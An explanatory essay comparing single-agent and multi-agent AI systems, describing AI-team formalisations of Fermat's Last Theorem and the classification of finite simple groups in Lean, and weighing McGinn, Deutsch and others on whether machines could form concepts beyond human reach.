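Many teams consist of copies of one model, each instructed to play a different role, such as coder, critic or editor. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned such teams into a single agent by rewriting each role as a skill, a set of instructions that the agent can choose to follow. The single agent did the whole job in one call to the model instead of the three or four that the team had needed.

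| Task | Team accuracy | Single-agent accuracy | Team tokens | Single-agent tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Writing code | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Linking facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

On average the single agent used 54 percent fewer tokens and took half as long. Most of the saving came from not having to repeat the task and earlier results to each new agent. The perfect scores for code mean little, because Li checked only that the code was grammatically valid, not that it worked.

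Li's conditions for replacing a team in this way are that the agents can take turns without losing information, share everything written so far and run on the same model. This rules out teams whose agents answer independently, hold private information, argue for opposite sides or use different models. These teams also come closest to being several minds by the criteria of memory, communication, decisions and goals.

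A single agent also has trouble when it has too many skills to choose from. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it picked the right skill more than 90 percent of the time when choosing from up to 20, but only about 20 percent of the time when choosing from 200. Much of the trouble came from skills with similar descriptions. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the 20 consisted of ten similar pairs. Sorting the skills into groups and choosing a group first raised the smaller model's accuracy from about 45 to about 84 percent in a test with large skill libraries. Both models date from 2024, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. A single agent can avoid the overhead of passing messages between agents, but with enough roles it needs a hierarchy, as a large organisation does.

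### Why the results differ

The most obvious conflict in these findings is that teams did much better in financial analysis but worse almost everywhere else. Part of the reason is that financial analysis required agents to search outside sources. Tran and Kiela's agents did not have to search, so a team could only divide up the reasoning.

The studies also compare teams with different baselines. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more turns but did not let it answer several times and take a majority vote. Their independent teams did not vote either, because the system just joined their outputs together. The poor results of these teams are therefore no evidence against majority voting, and the other teams' gains might have been smaller if they had been compared with voting. This matters most for tasks with short answers, because longer outputs such as financial reports are hard to vote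 on.

The result of a comparison also depends on what the researchers hold equal. In a pilot, Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, because it had to reread the conversation at every turn. Yang and Shi therefore counted only the tokens the agents wrote, since otherwise the team would have used most of its token allowance rereading the same text. A company that pays for both reading and writing might reach a different conclusion from the same conversations.

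Despite these differences, the studies support using a single agent by default for a short task when the agent can see all the information it needs, especially if it can also answer several times and take a vote among its answers. Using a team requires a specific reason, such as having several sources that agents can search separately.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The largest projects with AI teams have been in formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. A program called Lean does the checking. The rewriting is extremely slow for people because a published proof skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of earlier work, while Lean accepts no gaps.

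Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a project to formalise a proof of the theorem, which they expected to take years. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised a proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic.

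The company's account gives these figures:

- Dozens of agents worked in parallel, all running on an internal research model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1.
- They wrote about six billion tokens.
- The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

People gave the agents very little direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. A typical instruction was to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents had a great deal of human work to build on, including a published version of Wiles's argument, Lean's main library of mathematics and 106 files from earlier projects.

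The first attempts also used many agents, but they failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic and Columbia University, had built with colleagues. The platform's central idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

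Suppose theorem A follows from two simpler statements, B and C. One agent proves that B and C together imply A. Two other agents can prove B and C at the same time, or split them into even simpler statements. None of them has to read the others' proofs, because the statements contain everything they need. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results that already exist. When an agent proved the last open statement on the eleventh day, the proofs of all the statements that depended on it, including Fermat's theorem, were complete within seconds.

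Agents also checked one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. This was necessary because a correct proof that B implies A is wasted work if B is false. On the last day, one reviewer relied on a general argument to approve a false statement, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case. The agents were also poor at estimating how long work would take. They estimated that one step would take "weeks", but a single agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes.

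Most of what the agents wrote did not end up in the proof. They wrote six billion tokens for 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens per line, while a line of Lean might take 10 or 20. The rest presumably went to reasoning, reviews, messages and failed attempts. But the agents used about 97 percent of the theorems they proved on the platform, so the shared tree seems to have prevented most of the duplication that ruined the first attempts.

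A much smaller team can use the same method. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The Enormous Theorem in 24 days

The other project concerned an even longer proof. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof that the list of them is complete runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In an online discussion by the Lean community (2024), one participant thought the proof's length made it "hopeless" to ask people to formalise it, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.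 The participant added that its arguments use much less advanced theory than those for Fermat's theorem.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had met this challenge in 24 days. It too used dozens of agents, but its staff directed them. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. No one person could easily check 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, so by finding these errors the agents added to the human proof as well as translating it.

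### Why a proof checker suits a large team

A proof checker such as Lean removes several of the problems that limit other teams, including the need for agents to vote. If each attempt at a statement has a 5 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. A majority vote among such agents would be useless, but Lean can identify a correct proof even if every other attempt fails. Copies of one model may still all fail on the same statement.

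A checker also keeps errors from building up. If agents wrote 29,500 theorems without one, and each theorem had a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be less than one in a trillion. With a checker, an agent can rely on another agent's result without reading the proof, so agents need to send each other only the statement. Anthropic's agents could therefore work on a proof far too long for any of them to read. Even at one token per line, it would fill a million-token context window 13 times.

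The tree also avoids much of the waiting that serial depth usually causes. An agent in Minecraft cannot place the stone until it knows the recipe, but an agent working on a proof can use a precise statement before anyone has proved it. Agents can therefore work on the top and bottom of a long chain of reasoning at the same time. This works best when someone already knows roughly what the steps are, as with both of these theorems. A team looking for a completely new proof might not know which statements to write down.

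Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the standard one in Lean's library. Checking statements one at a time can also miss circular reasoning, in which A depends on B and B on A, so the company rechecked the whole tree afterwards. Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted because of a bug its developers have since fixed. Anthropic used two independent checkers as well as Lean, so such a bug is much less likely to have affected its proof.

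Few other kinds of work have a checker this good. Software tests come closest, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. It can take months to find out whether a business plan or a medical diagnosis was right. We can therefore learn little from the success of these two projects about how well dozens of agents would work on such problems.

### Fewer tokens or less time

The controlled experiments and the large projects provide evidence on different questions because they differ so much in scale. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which one agent can write in 48 seconds at 100 tokens a second. That fits easily into one context window, and the agent can finish in time without dividing the work. The Fermat project used more than a million times as many tokens, which would have taken a single agent almost two years to write at the same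 speed.

This single agent would quite possibly have needed fewer tokens, because it would not have had to explain its plans to others or read their reviews. Neither company tested whether a team was more efficient. But to finish as quickly as the team, the single agent would have had to use less than 2 percent of the team's tokens, which seems very unlikely given that the proof is 13 million lines long.

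The limit on context is less absolute than the limit on time. In principle, one agent could also have completed the proof by using the tree of statements as its memory, working on one theorem at a time and dropping each proof from its context once Lean had accepted it. The other agents mainly added speed. Finishing in 11 days took the equivalent of about 63 agents writing without pause at 100 tokens a second.

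A single agent running 63 times as fast could have produced as much text in the same time, but it would cost far more on present hardware. For work that divides this well, a team can therefore meet a deadline for less money, even if it uses more tokens.

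## Whether some ideas lie beyond any number of human-level minds

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked faster than any person could, but the main ideas in the proof came from Wiles and other mathematicians. Most of the advantages that machines have over brains are likewise in speed, memory and the ability to run as many copies. Bostrom's third form of superintelligence, quality, seems to require something else, such as ideas that a human-level mind could not reach with any amount of time or help. Philosophers disagree about whether such ideas exist.

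### Closed minds and universal explainers

McGinn's argument for closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), starts from the fact that a monkey can grasp things a rat cannot, and a person can grasp things a monkey cannot. He calls a mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. He then argues that human minds are closed to whatever explains consciousness:

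1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience.
2. Introspection tells us about experience, but not how experience depends on the brain.
3. Looking at the brain shows us only things arranged in space, and nothing of that kind explains experience.
4. When we infer something hidden to explain what we see, we use concepts much like those we apply to what we see, so inference does not lead to the missing property either.
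5. We have no other way to find it, so it is closed to us, though another kind of mind might find it simple.

The fourth step is the weakest, because physicists have inferred curved spacetime and quantum states, which resemble nothing that anyone has seen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas we can at least state the problem of consciousness. But being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand the answer. McGinn's general point holds even if he is wrong about consciousness, since every other species has limits and it would be surprising if ours had none.

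The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is a good reason why ours has none. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares minds with computers. A pocket calculator can do only a few things, but a machine with a small set of basic operations and enough memory is universal, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch believes that people crossed a similar threshold and became universal explainers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

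1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process.
2. Every mind is a physical process, so such a computer could reproduce the thoughts of any mind, however advanced.
3. People can carry out any computation, using paper if necessary, and can create explanations of any kind.
4. So people could understand anything that any other mind could. They lack only time and memory, and machines can supply more of both.

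People can carry out any computation without necessarily understanding it. For example, a person could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand. For a model with 440 billion weights, each token takes about 880 billion operations, or almost 28,000 years at one operation a second. If the model was writing in Chinese, a person who couldn't read Chinese would eventually produce a correct sentence without knowing what it meant.

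Deutsch therefore also needs the claim that people can create explanations of any kind, which the theory of computation does not establish. He defends it partly by arguing that anyone who says something in nature is beyond all explanation is appealing to the supernatural. That is a fair reply to people who say no mind could explain consciousness, but a weaker one to McGinn, who thinks the explanation is natural and that only our kind of mind is unable to find it.

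### A proof too long to read

The two views differ on very long proofs. A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 12 years to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat formalisation. At that pace, a proof of a trillion lines would take about 950,000 years.

On Deutsch's view, the reader of the longer proof lacks only time. McGinn could agree, because cognitive closure concerns concepts, and every line of the proof might use only concepts the reader already has. A proof can be impossible to follow in practice without being an example of closure.

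Someone who lived long enough to check every line of a very long proof might still not see why the theorem is true. To understand a proof, mathematicians usually look for a short outline that makes the details unsurprising. Perhaps the long proof has such an outline, but it depends on a concept that nobody has thought of. Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger set of axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, and a good new concept can have a similar effect in practice. McGinn and Deutsch would then disagree about whether people could ever form the concept.

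Alternatively, there may be no short outline. A mind that could keep a trillion lines in view might see how they fit together, while we could only confirm that each one follows. Deutsch could still say that we lack only memory. He may be right, but that is little reassurance, because lacking that much memory would leave us as far behind as lacking concepts would.

### Better equipped or better at thinking

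Some critics say that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for intelligence with better equipment. People who predict superintelligence point to faster signals, larger memories, exact copies and shared knowledge, none of which is a new way of thinking. In one version of the argument, any system has eight basic ways to respond to missing information, scarce resources or conflicting demands, and more computing power makes it better at all eight but doesn't add a ninth. The same critics argue that if a machine could not explain its result to a person with unlimited time, we would have no reason to call the result intelligent.

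The argument about the eight ways is too broad, because it also applies to chimpanzees. They too face scarce resources and conflicting demands, and presumably respond to them in some of the same ways. If the list is complete, a chimpanzee and a mathematician differ only in their equipment and in how well each uses it. A machine that was only better equipped could then be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees. Similarly, universal computers share a very short list of basic operations, but we can learn almost nothing from that list about what a particular program can do.

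The proposed test is also too strict, since a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody can follow. The result would be correct and perhaps useful, even if the machine that produced it could never explain it to us.

Better equipment can turn failure into success when a task requires a minimum level of performance. Wolfram mentions that people can fly helicopters but never managed to control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital flight controllers handled most of the control. A pilot who corrects the rotors too slowly crashes, and extra time to think afterwards does not help. Yet engineers understand how a quadcopter flies, so the controller's advantage does not come from an idea that people lack.

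The critics are therefore right that greater speed, more memory and more minds do not by themselves imply thoughts we could never follow. But they have not shown that the gap in ability would be small, or that we would find every idea that a system with enough memory would find.

### What a larger brain might add

Wolfram's essay on larger brains is more specific about what those ideas might be like. He suggests that with a vocabulary of perhaps millions of words, a larger brain could use one word where we need a phrase, so its language would be faster and have simpler grammar. Technical jargon is a small-scale example and shows the drawbacks, since it takes longer to learn and makes it harder to say something slightly different from what it was designed for.

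Artificial neural networks may already have millions of concepts in a loose sense. Researchers find clusters in their internal activity, and most match no word in any human language. But Wolfram asks whether these clusters are useful abstractions or just convenient ways for one part of a network to compress data for the next. People can apply a word like "rock" in many situations and pass it on to others, but most of the clusters have not proved useful in this way.

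A larger working memory would also allow deeper nesting. Most people lose track of "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", although it is grammatical. They can work it out on paper: the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. People can overcome this limit with a simple tool, as Deutsch would expect.

Higher abstraction is the most interesting of Wolfram's suggestions. His example is operations that act on other operations instead of on things. Suppose "double" multiplies a number by 2, and "twice" means performing any operation two times. Doubling twice multiplies a number by 4. Applying "twice" to itself gives "do it four times", which turns doubling into multiplication by 16. Applying "do it four times" to "twice" gives "do it 16 times", which turns doubling into multiplication by 65,536. Each step is simple, but it quickly gets hard to keep track of what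 is acting on what.

People learning to use such constructs in Wolfram's programming language typically spend months or years on particular cases before they can think at the next level, and can move up only one level at a time. Wolfram suspects that a larger brain would help by remembering more cases at once. It could also know more fields in depth, and so notice analogies between distant fields that no single person knows well enough to connect.

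Some of Wolfram's observations favour Deutsch. He says that most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different once he understands them, and that programming ideas that seemed obscure 40 years ago now take only education to understand. Others favour McGinn. Wolfram compares a person listening to a much larger brain to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". He suspects that reaching higher abstractions takes a mixture of education and capacity. This is informed speculation, based mostly on one person's experience of designing a language, and nobody has tested it on a brain larger than ours.

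### The abstraction barrier

If there is an abstraction barrier, machines trained on human writing are limited to concepts people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner and give two arguments for it.

The philosophical argument comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which is about consciousness. The voltage in a computer chip varies continuously and represents a 0 or a 1 only because engineers decided which voltages count as which. Lerchner holds that all symbolic computation depends on someone dividing up the physical world in this way, and that only an agent with experiences can do so. Genewein and colleagues apply this to discovery. If Lerchner is right, a computer can rearrange the symbols that people have connected to the world, but it cannot find new basic concepts by itself.

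Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, this further conclusion seems doubtful. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from some poisons, so it sorts a continuous chemical world into useful categories, though few people think it experiences anything. A machine with sensors and feedback might sort the world in new ways too. *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a critique of Lerchner's paper, also objects that nothing about biological brains is magical, even if we don't yet know how they produce consciousness.

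The other argument is a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but the only science in that text was known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it "highly improbable" that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models learned the concepts of force and causality from people, who had worked them out from observation over a very long time.

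Their prediction is probably right, but no person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. Einstein's theory came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and physicists needed new instruments, new mathematics and each other's work to get there. A fair test would give the models the same help. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe concept discovery as a slow effort by a whole society. They add that any new concept has to be confirmed by experiments, which take time however fast the machine thinks. If that is the main barrier, it would slow machines to the pace of experimental science but wouldn't stop them at the human level.

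### Models that know only old science

Researchers have begun to run versions of this experiment. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it would discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test is fairer because by 1911 physicists already had special relativity and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

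*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a current model to ignore everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Several teams have instead trained models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, in *Introducing talkie*.

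| Model | Text from before | Training text | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion tokens | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| Talkie | 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

None of them is known to have rediscovered a major theory. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that Hla gave his model the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. He also gave it descriptions of puzzling observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Most of its answers failed and merely imitated the style of old physics books.

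Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie, a model that had never read about digital computers, could learn something invented after its cut-off. They showed it examples of short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and it wrote some correct programs of its own. This is impressive, but learning to program from examples is much easier than inventing programming.

These results are weak evidence for a barrier, because the models are small by current standards and a modern model trained only on old text might do better. A shortage of text is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-1900 was trained on about 13 times as much text as a person would read in 30 years at eight hours a day. Einstein read far less, but he had also seen and handled the physical world, and he learned much more from each page.

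A success would also be hard to interpret. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and according to Zhang, the model limited to 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Researchers also know which observations turned out to matter. Hla trained *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a later version of his model, specifically to reason about evidence that conflicts with nineteenth-century physics, according to its description. Physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which of many small discrepancies deserved a new theory, and that may have been the hardest part.

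An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues is closer to discovery from raw observation. As Zhang describes it, they gave a model the movements of planets in many simulated solar systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a good deal about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of one law for all of them. One would expect this from a system that predicts well without forming the concept behind the predictions. This single experiment used a specialised model, so we can't infer from it what a more general system could do.

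In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the problem lies in how language models work. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws conclusions from given premises, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms, because axioms are what deductions start from. So he must have used abduction, which Zahavy says language models are "structurally incapable" of doing at the level required. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out their consequences.

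This is a good account of what Einstein did, but it doesn't show that a language model could not do it. Models can propose explanations, as Hla's did with its pulses of light, but they have not yet shown that they can recognise which strange proposal is worth ten years of work. Zahavy suggests giving them simulations of the physical world to test their ideas in, which seems sensible whether or not he is right about their present design.

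### Whether a group could get past the barrier

Genewein and colleagues reply that the barrier would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. Even if each AI stayed near the human level, a collective could far exceed that level through larger numbers and higher speeds.

This seems right for problems that existing concepts can solve. But adding members does not obviously help if none of them can form the concept a problem requires. In Hong and Page's relay, a diverse team succeeds only because whenever one agent gets stuck, some other agent can make progress. Copies of one model would all lack the same concept, just as they share the same errors.

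The reply also fits poorly with Genewein and colleagues' own standard, which requires a superintelligence to outperform human experts who can invent new concepts during their ten years of work. A collective that could only recombine existing concepts might outperform those experts on most problems but not on the few that need a new one.

A more promising version of the reply is that forming a concept may itself be a group activity. The modern concept of energy, for example, took decades of work by physicists, engineers and doctors who each understood part of it. If a group of AI agents could run experiments, criticise one another's definitions and keep the useful ones, it might form concepts that no member could form alone. The agents would need to keep learning as they worked, but the weights of most current models don't change during use.

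### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems produced a great deal of new mathematics in 2026, so we can now ask whether it contains new ideas. One of the best examples is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October.

Suppose many people each have to choose one of several colours, and each rule links two people so that either one's colour determines the other's. If all the rules can hold at once, finding the colours is easy, because you can pick a colour for one person, work out the others from the rules, and try another colour if the rules conflict. According to the unique games conjecture, the problem becomes very hard when even a few rules must be broken. With enough colours, no fast method could then distinguish cases in which nearly all the rules can hold from cases in which hardly any can, unless P equals NP. If the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no fast method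 can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones for many optimisation problems.

Proving this requires turning a problem already known to be hard into a set of such rules. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the AI's proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years and was well placed to recognise an adaptation of existing methods, so her statement is good evidence that the idea is new.

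The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are harder to judge. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released them on the same day in November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Two systems reaching the same result at about the same time might mean that existing ideas had made it ready to solve. But Newton and Leibniz developed calculus, which was certainly new, independently and within a few years of each other.

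In mathematics, AI does not seem to depend more than people do on searching for counterexamples, which may take more patience than insight. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

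A counterexample can also contain a new idea. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on brute force. He adds that the AI was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and he does not rank the result with Einstein's discoveries.

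### New definitions and new concepts

These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat or rearrange what people have written. It is less clear whether they are evidence against the abstraction barrier, because that depends on what makes a concept fundamentally new.

Mathematicians can define almost every concept in terms of simpler ones. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition uses division, which we can define through multiplication, multiplication as repeated addition, and addition as repeated counting. A formal system such as Lean starts from a few basic notions and builds everything else from them. If a concept is fundamentally new only when nobody can define it in existing terms, then calculus was not fundamentally new, and a machine could do all of modern mathematics without forming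 a fundamentally new concept.

The barrier is more interesting if it concerns the ability to choose, from endlessly many possible definitions, the few that make hard problems easier. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is evidence that machines have at least some of this ability, but people had already chosen the problem. All 32 problems in djbinder's count were questions that mathematicians had asked, often for decades. It would be stronger evidence if mathematicians began to organise their own work around questions and definitions that an AI had proposed.

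Physics is harder in another way, because a concept such as force has to fit with measurements as well as with other concepts, and no proof checker can confirm that it matches the measurements. Success in mathematics therefore does not show whether AI could find such a concept in raw data. The experiment with simulated planets suggests that learning to predict accurately is not enough to find one, and the models trained on old text have not yet provided a convincing counterexample.

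The same results also bear on the dispute between McGinn and Deutsch. After an AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, human mathematicians soon simplified the argument, so they could understand the idea even though people had missed it. More cases like this would favour Deutsch. A much better case for McGinn would be a short, computer-checked proof that experts still could not explain after years of study. The proof would have to be short because, if it were very long, we could not tell whether we lacked a concept or only the time to read it.
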